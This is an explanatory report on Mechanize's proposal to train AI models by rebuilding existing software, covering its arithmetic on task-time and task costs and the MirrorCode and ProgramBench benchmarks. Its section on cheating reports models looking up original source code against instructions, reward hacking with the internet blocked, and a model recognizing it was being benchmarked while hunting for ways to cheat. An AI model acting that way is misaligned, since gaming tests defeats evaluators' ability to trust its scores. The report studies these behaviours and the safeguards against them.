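# Mechanize's "GPT-3 moment for RL" and the case for replication training

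## What did Mechanize argue, and what is replication training?

Replication training is a proposed way of training AI models. A model tries to rebuild existing software, and a grading program scores the copy by comparing its behavior with the original's. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of the San Francisco company Mechanize, proposed it in a June 2025 essay, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. RL is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The founders thought that RL was producing narrow skills because it drew on too few kinds of task, and that existing software was the best source of more.

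All three founders came from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures what AI models can do. They launched Mechanize in April 2025, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Mechanize builds software environments in which models practice and sells them to the leading AI labs, so its founders had a commercial interest in their conclusion. Besiroglu compared the work to making "a very boring video game", according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. In August 2026, Google was discussing a deal worth about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). By September 12, Google had completed the hiring deal and Besiroglu had moved to Google DeepMind, according to a Chinese-language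 news summary, 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

### One pass of reinforcement learning

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. RL comes afterwards, and its basic unit is the task. Mechanize likens a task to a take-home assessment for a coding agent. The agent gets an assignment in a prompt, has time and space to work on it, and receives a numerical score from a grader. Tasks take place in an environment, such as a container (a sealed-off virtual computer) that holds code and the tools for working on it.

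Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the grader runs a set of tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The model makes 64 separate attempts, or rollouts, which is the group size that *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) gives for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The rollouts differ because the model picks each word partly at random. If 16 of them pass, the average score is 0.25. In the simplest version of the method, this average is subtracted from each score, so each passing rollout counts as +0.75 and each failing one as −0.25. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers in proportion to these values, making the choices in passing rollouts more likely and those in failing ones less likely, and then moves on to the next task.

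Nobody shows the model a correct fix, so it learns nothing from a task if all 64 rollouts fail. Every rollout then scores 0, which is also the average, so there is nothing to adjust. The same happens when all 64 pass. RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) wanted to start with data from human professionals for this reason, and to use RL only after that, in *How to fully automate software engineering*.

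### From narrow practice to general skill

The June essay starts with how developers used language models before GPT-3. To sort film reviews into favorable and unfavorable, a developer would fine-tune a pretrained model, that is, train it further on labeled reviews. To produce translations, a developer would fine-tune another copy on translations. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, made much of this unnecessary. A user could put a few examples in the prompt and the same model would continue the pattern, whatever the task was. Researchers call this few-shot ability, and GPT-3 acquired it from one long training run on a large and varied body of text.

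Barnett and colleagues argued that RL in mid-2025 was where language modeling had been before GPT-3. Labs tuned pretrained models on a few specialized environments, and the resulting skills failed outside the situations used in training. If the problem was the same, training across thousands of varied environments might solve it by producing a model that could adapt quickly to new tasks. But no such collection of environments existed, and they thought the model might need practice equivalent to about 10,000 years of human working time. Pretraining had avoided a similar difficulty by using text that people had already written for other purposes, and replication training would use existing software in the same way.

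Mechanize's argument depends mainly on the claim that training on more varied tasks makes models generalize better. The founders had defended this claim three weeks earlier in the May essay on software engineering, where Erdil and colleagues called poor generalization "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". They argued that training on only a few tasks produces a model that fits the quirks of those tasks, while training on many rich tasks produces one with more general competence. They asked readers to imagine training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980, which would be too little however much computing power one had. They considered the training environments of 2025 about as limited, and compared using them to learning software engineering without internet access, virtual machines, or the ability to work with more than two people at once.

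They also granted that current learning algorithms are much less efficient than the human brain. A skeptic can therefore accept everything they observed about brittle models but reject their "data problem" diagnosis and blame the algorithm instead. Distinguishing the two explanations would require holding the algorithm fixed, varying the number of environments, and testing the models on new tasks. The May essay contains no such experiment.

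In July the founders added a historical comparison in *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025). AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, used more computing power in training than GPT-3 did, yet it could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, produce code and translate. The founders attribute the difference mainly to training data. The comparison is loose, because AlphaGo Zero learned by RL from games against itself, and its network could output only Go moves and an estimate of who was winning. No change of data would have let it write an essay. The comparison does support the claim that using a great deal of computing power in one narrow environment produces a narrow skill, but it is no evidence either way on whether the same method spread over thousands of environments would produce a broad one.

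### Rebuilding a hashing tool

A replication task consists mainly of a detailed specification and a reference implementation, the original program whose behavior the copy must match. Mechanize suggested starting with small command-line tools for obscure hashing and encryption algorithms, then moving on to websites, professional software and games.

For example, a hashing tool called foldsum reads a file and prints a short fingerprint, so that two people can check whether they have the same file.

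1. The model receives a specification several pages long. Foldsum cuts its input into blocks of 64 bytes, pads the last block, mixes each block into a running 256-bit value through 24 rounds of arithmetic, and prints the final value as 64 hexadecimal digits. The specification also covers the tool's options and error messages.
2. The original program stays outside the model's container. The model has an empty folder, a compiler, and a few sample inputs with the correct outputs.
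3. The model writes its own version, tries it on the samples, and submits it.
4. The grader runs both programs on 1,000 hidden inputs. Among them are an empty file, a file of exactly 64 bytes, a file of several gigabytes and a command with a misspelled option.
5. The grader compares the two sets of outputs byte for byte and turns the matches into a score.

Suppose the model misreads the padding rule, so its version fails whenever a file's length is an exact multiple of 64 bytes. If 120 of the 1,000 hidden inputs have such lengths, the other 880 outputs match, and a grader that gives partial credit returns 0.88. Mechanize describes a stricter standard, in which the copy either behaves identically or doesn't, and a grader built on that standard returns 0. Under strict scoring, 64 rollouts that each contain one small slip all get 0, and the model learns nothing from them.

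The builder hides the inputs because a program could otherwise pass by storing a table of right answers. In an ordinary coding task, somebody has to work out the correct output for each test. Here the reference implementation computes it for as many inputs as the builder wants to generate, and the builder doesn't need to understand the algorithm. Mechanize calls the resulting criteria objective, which is fair, though a match on 1,000 inputs does not prove a match on all of them, and a careless choice of inputs would let the padding error through.

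Mechanize later built a similar test, GBA Eval (May 2026). It gives a coding agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, according to another Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). The task is close to rebuilding a program but not quite the same, because an emulator reproduces the behavior of a machine, in this case a handheld games console.

Mechanize argued that copying old programs could teach widely useful skills, and gave the example of a 10,000-line encryption tool. To rebuild it, Mechanize expected, a model would have to read detailed instructions closely and follow them without errors. It would have to notice and recover from its own mistakes, and maintain its standard over work that might take a person a month. It would also have to persist through obstacles when it could easily settle for a version that only looked good enough. The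 padding error in foldsum illustrates this last point, since the faulty version works on most files and only a model that keeps testing after apparent success will find the error.

All this is plausible, but the June essay reports no training run, so the list is a set of predictions. The skills on it are also all skills in execution, because the specification already settles what the program should do. A grader that only compares outputs would give code that no other engineer could maintain the same score as a clean version.

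### How far the GPT-3 comparison holds

The comparison accurately describes what Mechanize wanted to change. Task-by-task fine-tuning before GPT-3 resembles RL on a few environments in 2025, and in both cases people had already produced a great deal of material that nobody had yet used for the purpose. The comparison has also held up well as a forecast of where the labs would put their effort. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the founders' former institute, describe RL environments as having become central to how frontier labs train their models. This supports the forecast about environments in general, but it is little evidence about replication training in particular.

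The parallel between software and web text is weaker. Mechanize observes that software, like language, is abundant on the internet, but it is much less obvious that finished training tasks are. Text needs no grader because the next word of a sentence serves as the answer, so any web page was usable as training data more or less as it stood. To turn an old program into a task, a person or an automated process has to get it running in a container, find or write a detailed enough specification, generate inputs that test unusual cases, and check that the grader accepts correct copies.

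RL also teaches a model less per token than pretraining does, as Toby Ord explains in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In pretraining, every token (a word or part of a word) gives the model something to learn from. In RL, the model may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a score. In their August 2025 essay, Erdil and colleagues put a typical frontier rollout at around 100,000 tokens. A group of 64 rollouts then comes to about 6.4 million tokens, for which a grader that returns only pass or fail provides at most 64 bits of information. Partial credit provides somewhat more. These bits are valuable because they concern whether a whole job came out right, which next-word prediction does not measure. Still, nobody should expect broad RL to be as efficient as learning from text was.

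Moreover, GPT-3's training began from random numbers, whereas RL on language models begins with a model already trained on much of the web. The founders accept this, and wrote in May that neither human data nor RL alone would have produced the best models of the time. But it changes what a "GPT-3 moment" would mean. GPT-3 made a stage of training unnecessary for many uses, while broad RL would expand a stage that still depends on pretraining. If a model adapted well to new tasks after broad RL, pretraining would be partly responsible, and estimating its share would require a comparison with the same pretrained model after narrow RL.

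Variety may be the most serious difference. A web corpus contains legal argument, recipes, quarrels and poems, and predicting it well requires some grasp of each. Replication tasks can involve a thousand different programs, but the assignment is always to make a copy that matches a description. The programs may well differ enough to produce general skill in software, but it is harder to see why they would produce general skill in other areas.

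### Limits the authors conceded

Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that good tests are hard to produce and take substantial engineering effort. Mechanize's own account of its work supports this. The company tells prospective engineers that a first attempt at a grader is very rarely good enough, because graders can be unfair, incomplete, inconsistent from run to run, or wrong. In one of its examples, a model is told to push its work to the main branch, the primary version of the code. The model makes its own copy of the repository and pushes to the main branch there. The grader checks only the original repository, finds no change, and gives a score of zero.

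Mechanize also admitted that exact replication is unusual work. Engineers do it when they port a program to a new system, rewrite an aging one, or make a clean-room copy (one written without sight of the original code), but they spend most of their time on other work. Mechanize seems to have spent much of its time on other work too. The sample tasks in the same account include questioning a simulated stakeholder about a display bug and checking a new feature for unspecified problems, and none involves copying an existing program. The company grades such work with a combination of ordinary tests and a written rubric that a language model applies.

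The July essay also shifts the emphasis away from replication training, which it does not mention. In it, Besiroglu and colleagues wanted full-time specialists to spend months putting their tacit knowledge into environments. The two essays could be reconciled if old software supplied most of the practice and specialists supplied the rest, but that is still somewhat different from the June prediction that replication training would be the next paradigm in AI.

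Mechanize's founders saw replication training as a bridge to some later method, much as pretraining had been a bridge to it. On whether it would unlock the full automation of labor, they wrote, "We doubt it." A model might complete very complex software projects from precise specifications and still be poor at management, or at planning outside software. Much of that work is hard to grade automatically. In May the founders gave the examples of a customer who cannot say exactly what they want and code that causes problems later. In July they added that no simple scoring script can tell whether an AI would make an effective lawyer. Their timelines were correspondingly long. The Decoder reports that Barnett expected agents that can handle any computer-based job in 10 to 20 years, while Besiroglu and Erdil estimated 20 to 30.

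## How much practice and human labor would it take?

The June essay's 10,000 years of practice are measured in what it calls model-facing task-time, the time people would need to do the tasks a model trains on. Construction labor, the time people would need to build those tasks, is a separate quantity that is easily confused with it. The two can differ enormously, and construction labor determines whether anyone can afford the plan.

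### Where the 10,000 years comes from

Barnett and colleagues based their estimate on DeepSeek-R1, which they say trained on roughly 600,000 math problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years without sleep or weekends, which they rounded to six. R1's RL stage used about 6×10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs). They thought RL would need about 1,000 times as much, or 6×10²⁶ FLOP, to match the compute frontier labs were using for pretraining. Scaling six years by the same factor gives 6,000 years. They were unsure how future training runs would differ from R1's, so they offered 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

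The multiplication is right, but it assumes that compute and task-time grow in step. The relation behind it is roughly:

task-hours = RL compute ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per task-hour × group size × epochs)

Here "tokens per task-hour" means the number of tokens in one rollout divided by the hours a person would need for the task, and epochs are passes through the whole set of tasks. The founders' figures for R1 imply about 1.2×10¹⁹ FLOP per task-hour, counting all rollouts and epochs. If that number were ten times larger, the same budget would cover about 600 years of task-time instead of 6,000. This could easily happen, since a model ten times as large needs about ten times the compute per token.

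The number of tokens per task-hour could also be lower. Suppose R1 wrote 10,000 tokens on a five-minute problem, or 120,000 per task-hour. Suppose also that a later model finishes a software project in 500,000 tokens, and that the project would take a person a 160-hour working month. That is only about 3,100 tokens per task-hour, so with everything else unchanged, the budget would cover more than 200,000 years of tasks. These token counts are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on assuming that an hour of software work takes as many tokens as an hour of math problems.

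The starting figure is doubtful too. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which includes a reconstruction of how DeepSeek's researchers arrived at R1, places about 600,000 reasoning samples in a supervised fine-tuning step, where the model learns by imitating selected solutions rather than from scores on its own attempts. The number of problems in the RL stage may therefore have been quite different. If it was a tenth as large and the compute figure is correct, the estimate for the larger run falls from 6,000 years to 600.

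Barnett and colleagues also compared the 10,000 years with Windows Server 2008, Grand Theft Auto V and Red Hat Linux 7.1, each of which they said took on the order of 10,000 years of human effort. This comparison mixes working years with continuous years. A person on such a project works about 2,000 hours a year, while the estimate built on R1 counts all 8,760. Ten thousand continuous years is about 44,000 working years, so the practice would equal four or five such projects. The difference is tolerable in an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it matters when converting the years into jobs.

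A more basic problem is that the calculation estimates how much practice would fit in a pretraining-sized budget, not how much a model needs in order to generalize. Yet the founders ended the essay by describing "tens of thousands of years of task experience" as a requirement for robust performance. A model might need only 600 years of practice if the tasks are varied enough, or it might need more than 60,000.

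### From practice to construction labor

The founders did not estimate construction labor in either the June or the August essay, and Mechanize's later account of its work gives no total. In that account, however, Mechanize tells prospective engineers that a typical task takes roughly a week from idea to submission, with a single engineer responsible for all of it. That figure allows a rough calculation, which is not Mechanize's own.

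Ten thousand continuous years is about 88 million hours. If each task would take a person a working month, filling those hours would take about 550,000 tasks. At one engineer-week per task and 50 working weeks a year, building them would take about 11,000 engineer-years. Shorter tasks would make the total much larger, because more of them would have to be built to fill the same hours.

| Time a person would need for one task | Tasks in 10,000 continuous years | Construction labor at one engineer-week per task |
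|---|---|---|
| One month (160 hours) | 550,000 | 11,000 engineer-years |
| One week (40 hours) | 2.2 million | 44,000 engineer-years |
| One day (8 hours) | 11 million | 220,000 engineer-years |

An hour of construction labor yields four hours of practice if the tasks are month-long, but only 12 minutes if they are day-long. The lowest total in the table is about the effort that the founders attributed to making Grand Theft Auto V, so the project is large but possible. It is far beyond a small company like Mechanize, which had about 35 employees when it wrote the account. Even if each of them had finished a task every week, they would have built about 1,750 in a year.

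The one-week figure is probably too low for the top row. Mechanize does not state how long its typical task would take a person, and it expects future tasks to be complex enough to need teams of engineers. An engineer who needs a week to build a day-long task might need much longer to build a month-long one.

However, builders don't have to make every task separately. Barber and Denain say one computer-use environment, such as a clone of Excel, might support hundreds of tasks, although coding environments more often contain just one. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tentatively guessed that a good new class of environment takes human engineers a few days. If three days of work produced 100 usable month-long tasks, 550,000 of them would take only 66 engineer-years.

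That is less than a hundredth of the figure in the table, so the answer depends mostly on how many different tasks one piece of labor can produce. Lower cost alone doesn't justify choosing the low figure. A hundred variations on one task give the model many hours of practice but much less variety than a hundred separate tasks, and variety was the reason for building these environments.

A model learns nothing from a task that it always passes, so a lab would also have to keep replacing its easier tasks as its models improved. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%. The totals in the table are for one set of tasks, which might not stay useful for several generations of models.

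### The argument for expensive tasks

In August 2025, Erdil and the other founders argued that a lab wastes its computing power if it spends heavily on training with poor tasks. The amount a lab spends on compute to train on a task is therefore a guide to how much it should pay for the task itself.

To calculate that bill, they used the price of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which charged outside developers $15 per million output tokens. They took this price as the opportunity cost of the compute, since a lab could sell the same capacity to customers. They then estimated the length of a rollout. Rollouts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing problems from open-source projects, averaged about 20,000 tokens. Newer training tasks averaged around 100,000 in Mechanize's experience, and Epoch AI had observed lengths growing fivefold a year. One more year of growth would bring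 them to 500,000. With R1's group size, the sum is:

- 500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per rollout
- $7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 per task per training run
- $480 × 5 uses of the task = $2,400 over its lifetime

The assumed five uses include research runs as well as production runs. If the rollouts are 100,000 tokens long, the lifetime total is $480, which matches the founders' advice that labs in mid-2025 should not spend much less than $500 per task. The founders forecast that within about a year labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task to train their flagship models.

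Greenblatt's estimate of the compute cost is much lower, at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software engineering task. The difference comes from the price of a rollout. Greenblatt put a long one at $0.10 to $1, while Erdil and colleagues put it at $7.50. Their rollout counts are compatible, since Erdil and colleagues assumed 320 over a task's lifetime (five rounds of 64) and Greenblatt assumed 100 to 1,000. At Greenblatt's prices, 320 rollouts cost $32 to $320. Some of the gap may arise because the $7.50 is a retail price, which includes a profit margin and matches the lab's true cost only if it could have sold all of that capacity. Greenblatt may also have assumed shorter rollouts. The August figure looks reasonable for the longest tasks, but too high as an average for everything a lab trains on.

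The inference from compute cost to task price is also weaker than the arithmetic. The founders compared using cheap tasks with expensive compute to putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. The analogy supports buying good tires, but good tires still cost a small fraction of the car's price. Even if data and compute are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, the best split could still be ten dollars of compute for each dollar of data. In that case, $2,400 of compute would justify a $240 task. The founders could still be right that the two kinds of spending will rise together, since that prediction doesn't depend on the ratio between them.

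Greenblatt did agree that labs could reasonably spend a lot, and thought it might make sense to spend within the same order of magnitude on an environment as on the compute to train with it. A billion dollars would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. $100 pays for about an hour of a decent software engineer's time.

### What labs have paid

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI labs in early 2026. Several agreed on a rough range of $200 to $2,000 per task. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Exclusive deals, in which only one lab gets the material, cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. For some products, the environment is a separate expense. A typical copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack costs around $300,000.

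The top of the usual range is close to the founders' forecast of a few thousand dollars, but most of the range is well below it. The forecast period had several months left when Barber and Denain published, and the forecast was about flagship models, while the interviews covered the broader market. These seem to be the latest public prices per task, so the forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

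Later remarks from inside Mechanize point away from it, however. *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a June 2026 company podcast with Niederman, Yang and Erdil, contrasts RL environments with evals, the test sets researchers use to measure a model. Stephen Yang, an engineer, explained that labs need so many RL environments that they buy cheaper ones in very large quantities, and pay more per item for evals. Ege Erdil added that a typical run uses each training task "maybe a couple of times", because reusing it more would reduce variety. The compute used on any one task is therefore fairly small. Erdil then returned to the comparison with tires on an expensive car, this time as a reason to spend money on evals.

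The August essay used high compute costs to argue for expensive training tasks, but here one of its authors described the compute per training task as small. This is a considerable change of emphasis, though it does not directly contradict the earlier arithmetic, since each use in a run may still involve a full group of rollouts, and the five uses were spread over several runs.

Mechanize's wages suggest that its tasks cost more to build than most tasks sell for. Its advertisement *Junior Software Engineer* offers a base salary of $300,000, or about $6,000 a week. Mechanize advertised $100 an hour, or $4,000 for a 40-hour week, for interns, who are also responsible for whole tasks. The company could cover these costs by selling one task to several labs, charging for exclusivity, or making evals. In any case, it looks like a supplier at the expensive end of the market, so its one-week figure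 may overstate the labor in an ordinary task.

Market prices offer another test of the 10,000-year plan. At $200 to $2,000 each, 550,000 month-long tasks would cost between $110 million and $1.1 billion, and 11 million day-long tasks between $2.2 billion and $22 billion. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, so a leading lab could have afforded the month-long tasks at those prices by 2026. But a task that would take a person a month is more likely to be one of the rare ones that cost $20,000. At that price, the 550,000 tasks would cost $11 billion, more than half of the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain say OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

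### Abundant software and scarce engineers

The June and August essays differ on how tasks would be produced. In June, Barnett and colleagues expected abundant software to make task production efficient. In August, they predicted that labs would turn away from tasks generated in bulk by programs and from the work of low-paid contractors. Suppliers would instead have full-time experts craft each task individually.

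The two are compatible if each task is very long. A lab would then need relatively few tasks, and existing programs would provide difficult material for the experts to work from. The founders do not make this argument, though, and it relies on the top row of the table, where the cost of building a task is least certain.

In Mechanize's description of an engineer's week, quality assurance takes the most time. Finding an idea and building a first version of the grader is usually the easy part. The engineer then has to run a frontier model on the task, read what it did, correct the grader and run the model again. Each round can be slow because the rollouts are long. The engineer must also explain why models fail, using many sampled attempts, to show that the fault lies with the model, not the task. Engineers write little code themselves because coding agents do it faster, so they direct the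 agents to build features, write tests and analyze other agents' attempts.

A replication task would avoid some of this work because the builder would rely less on language-model graders, which can give the same submission different scores. The builder would still have to check the specification and hidden inputs, and make sure the task is neither trivial nor impossible.

Mechanize already automates part of the process and expects to automate more, including some of its quality assurance. If automation cut the work from a week to an hour per task, 550,000 tasks would need only about 275 engineer-years, and automated pipelines such as CodeMidas and ProgramGym aim for this kind of saving. Erdil was pessimistic about producing good eval tasks this way, arguing that a model is bad at judging which tasks are hard, useful or fair and so produces many bad ones. Barber and Denain found a related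 problem among human suppliers, who struggle to manage contractors and to make sure the contractors aren't just submitting a language model's work. Their interviewees said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while growing, and one thought finding experts was easier.

Human labor can even be cheaper than using a model. To grade the Game Boy Advance emulators in GBA Eval, Mechanize needs recordings of button presses from realistic play, which it can replay on each model's emulator to check that the game runs correctly. A working emulator can supply the correct picture for every frame of every game, but someone still has to play the games to produce the button presses. Niederman and colleagues estimated that a person could play through a whole game in about half an hour for about a dollar. Getting a language model just to the first platform might cost hundreds of dollars, and Erdil thought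 even that was optimistic.

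## Can existing software supply tasks that are hard and reliably graded?

Two benchmarks from 2026 test models on roughly the task that Mechanize had proposed for training, and they need the same parts as a training task. Epoch AI, the Mechanize founders' former institute, developed *MirrorCode* with METR, which measures what AI agents can do. The benchmark's 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) turns 200 open-source projects into tasks, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

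In both, the model gets documentation and a copy of the original program that it can run but not read. It writes its own version from scratch, without internet access, and the grader compares the two programs' behavior on a set of tests. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

### Why the scores differ

In MirrorCode's best-known result, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a command for editing date annotations. Under MirrorCode's rule they count as failures, though Epoch AI reasonably calls them near-perfect.

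Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks overall, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. Every model tested could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild any of the largest. Failed attempts still typically passed 90% or more of the tests. Epoch AI thought the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

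ProgramBench looked far harder. When it came out in May 2026, none of nine models had fully solved a single task, and the best of them, again Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks. Within a week, a co-author announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) that GPT-5.5 had solved one. The model solved it at two effort settings and in two languages, C and Python. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) still put the best models below 1%.

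| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the model can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Limits on one attempt | 1 billion tokens except on large programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Cost of an Opus 4.7 attempt | $251 for gotree | $3.81 on average |
| Best result at launch | 56% of tasks solved | No task solved |

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and others have since overtaken all the models tested, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do by late 2026. They are more useful for comparing the two designs. Epoch AI also runs a regularly updated MirrorCode leaderboard, which drops the small programs and allows each attempt 10 billion tokens and seven days. Epoch AI warns against comparing the leaderboard's scores with those in the original paper.

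Spending seems to explain the gap better than program size does. The median ProgramBench target has 8,635 lines of code, about half as many as gotree, and the smallest has 212. But the gotree run cost about 66 times as much as Opus 4.7's average attempt on ProgramBench. It also ran for more than twice the time that ProgramBench allows, though a longer time limit alone would have changed little, because Yang and colleagues found that the models submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs.

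The visible tests probably matter most. A MirrorCode agent can run its code against them at any time to see how many still fail. A ProgramBench agent has to come up with its own inputs, run them through both programs and notice any differences, so it gets no warning of a bug that its inputs don't trigger. Confirming this would require running the same programs under both sets of rules.

Some ProgramBench failures seem to come from carelessness. Chen and colleagues describe an attempt by GPT-5.5 on gomplate, a tool for filling in text templates. The agent read a full list of the tool's function groups on its fourth turn, never mentioned six of them again, left all six out of the final program, and failed 126 tests as a result. When the researchers had a separate agent first explore the original program and write a specification, test pass rates rose by 6.9% to 21.3% across four models.

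The all-or-nothing rule also makes scores on both benchmarks understate the quality of the programs. ProgramBench has a median of 770 tests per task. If a copy had a 99% chance of passing each test independently, it would pass all 770 about once in 2,300 attempts. Real failures cluster, so the true odds are better, but a solve rate near zero is compatible with programs that mostly work.

### What the tests can establish

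Mechanize claims that this kind of grading is objective, but that depends on well-chosen inputs. In ProgramBench, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses them. It reads the original program's source code, documentation and existing tests, runs the program on varied inputs, and records the results as tests. It then measures which lines of the source code those tests run, and writes more tests to cover the lines they missed.

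Yang and colleagues discard any test that the original program does not pass consistently, and any test that a dummy program passes. An automatic checker flags weak tests, such as those that only confirm that the program exited without an error, and the agent rewrites them. The dummy program passed 3.7% of tests on average with the checker, compared with 18.5% without it.

In a sample of 100 projects, the resulting tests run an average of 79.7% of the original's lines, while the developers' own tests run 56.8%. This is a good result for an automated process, though part of the advantage comes from projects that never had thorough tests. In 12 projects with dedicated tests of overall behavior, the generated tests ran slightly fewer lines than the dedicated ones, 62% compared with 66%. They ran under half of FFmpeg's lines and 13% of those in doxygen, which produces documentation from source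 code. A copy could get anything in the remaining lines wrong and still receive a perfect score. Running a line once is also weak evidence that the copy reproduces it correctly. Every file goes through foldsum's padding step, for example, but few would reveal the padding error.

Tests can also be unfair in the opposite direction, by checking behavior the model had no good reason to look for. The agent that writes ProgramBench's tests sees the source code, but the model being tested sees only the documentation and the running program. Yang and colleagues reply that the model can run the original program on any input, so it could discover every behavior the tests expect. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand.

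The reply is correct in principle, but a program accepts endless combinations of inputs and the model has to guess which ones matter. Gomplate's README gives a few examples and refers the reader to a website the model cannot open. The audit covered options and subcommands, so it does not show whether the tests give unusual inputs to the documented ones. MirrorCode reduces the problem by including example tests, and Epoch AI maintains that each task contains enough information to be fair.

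Withholding information can help with training. Given Mechanize's detailed specification, the model practices little besides implementation. If it has only a thin README and a running program, it must also work out what to build. Yang and colleagues compare this to asking a product manager what should happen when a user chooses some option. The task is a little easier than that, since running the program always gives exact, consistent results, but the model still practices forming a guess and testing it, which is a real engineering skill.

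But this increases the risk of tests that nobody could anticipate. Such a test does more damage in training than in a benchmark, where it lowers every model's score. In RL with all-or-nothing scoring, one impossible test makes every rollout fail, so the whole task is wasted.

### Cheating and memorized code

Tasks based on existing software often have public answers, a drawback that newly invented tasks lack. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access, told them not to cheat, and measured how often they did. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%, mostly for looking up the original source code. It flagged GPT-5 mini on 1%. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three models flagged most often, so the rates are rough, and detecting cheating afterwards looks unreliable.

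Both benchmarks therefore try to make cheating impossible. ProgramBench cuts off internet access, hides all its tests, and sets file permissions so that the model can run the original program but can't read the file to decompile it (convert it back into readable code). MirrorCode scores the model's code in a separate container without the original, so the code can't secretly call it. It also keeps the scoring out of the model's reach and hides an average of 34% of its tests, so that a table of memorized answers fails. When Epoch AI instructed agents to cheat in any way they could, none succeeded.

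These measures need constant attention. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team saw reward hacking, where models earn high scores without doing the intended task, even with the internet blocked while the models worked. On Snorkel's own benchmark of software tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed signs of recognizing that it was being benchmarked in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. These signs tended to appear when the agent was looking for ways to cheat, most often by searching for an existing solution.

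The targets are mostly open-source programs, so the models have probably seen their code in pretraining, and running a model in a container does not remove what it remembers. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of it and failed on others that did. Epoch AI concluded that memorization did not dominate the results, but could not rule out that it helped.

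As a different check, ProgramBench required models to use a different programming language from the original's, which should have lowered their scores if they were reciting code. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. These results are hard to interpret because a fall could mean that a model had lost access to remembered code or that it was weaker in the new language, and a model can translate remembered code anyway. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, study this last possibility, where a model reproduces a program's logic in different words and a search for matching text finds nothing.

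Some memorization is acceptable in a benchmark if readers treat the scores with caution. In training, memorization affects what the model learns. If the rollouts that pass are the ones in which the model recalled the original program, RL strengthens recall. Starting with obscure programs, as Mechanize suggests, would help because a model is less likely to have memorized them.

Writing new programs would help more, but it takes a lot of expert time. Columbia DAPLab reports that experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, averaging 16,900 lines, for a reverse-engineering benchmark. That is more than six working weeks per program. Writing new programs also gives up the abundance of existing software that made replication training attractive. The group still got 1,572 graded tasks from the 19 programs by producing many protected variants and several levels of difficulty.

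### Design and maintainability

ProgramBench lets models choose every part of a program's design, including the language and the arrangement of the files. Yang and colleagues looked at the copies that passed at least 75% of their tests. The median copy had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the original. Models wrote between 10% and 29% as many functions as the human developers had, and their functions were longer. In 39.5% of its attempts, GPT-5.4 never changed an existing file, so it essentially wrote the program once and submitted it.

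Some of this is harmless. A copy that fails a quarter of its tests may be short because it lacks features, and Python, which the models chose most often, usually needs fewer lines than C or Rust. Some engineers also prefer a few long files. But other people have to fix and extend most working software, and a program with a few very long functions is usually harder to change safely. RL that scores only whether the output matches would not reward a model for writing code that is easier to change.

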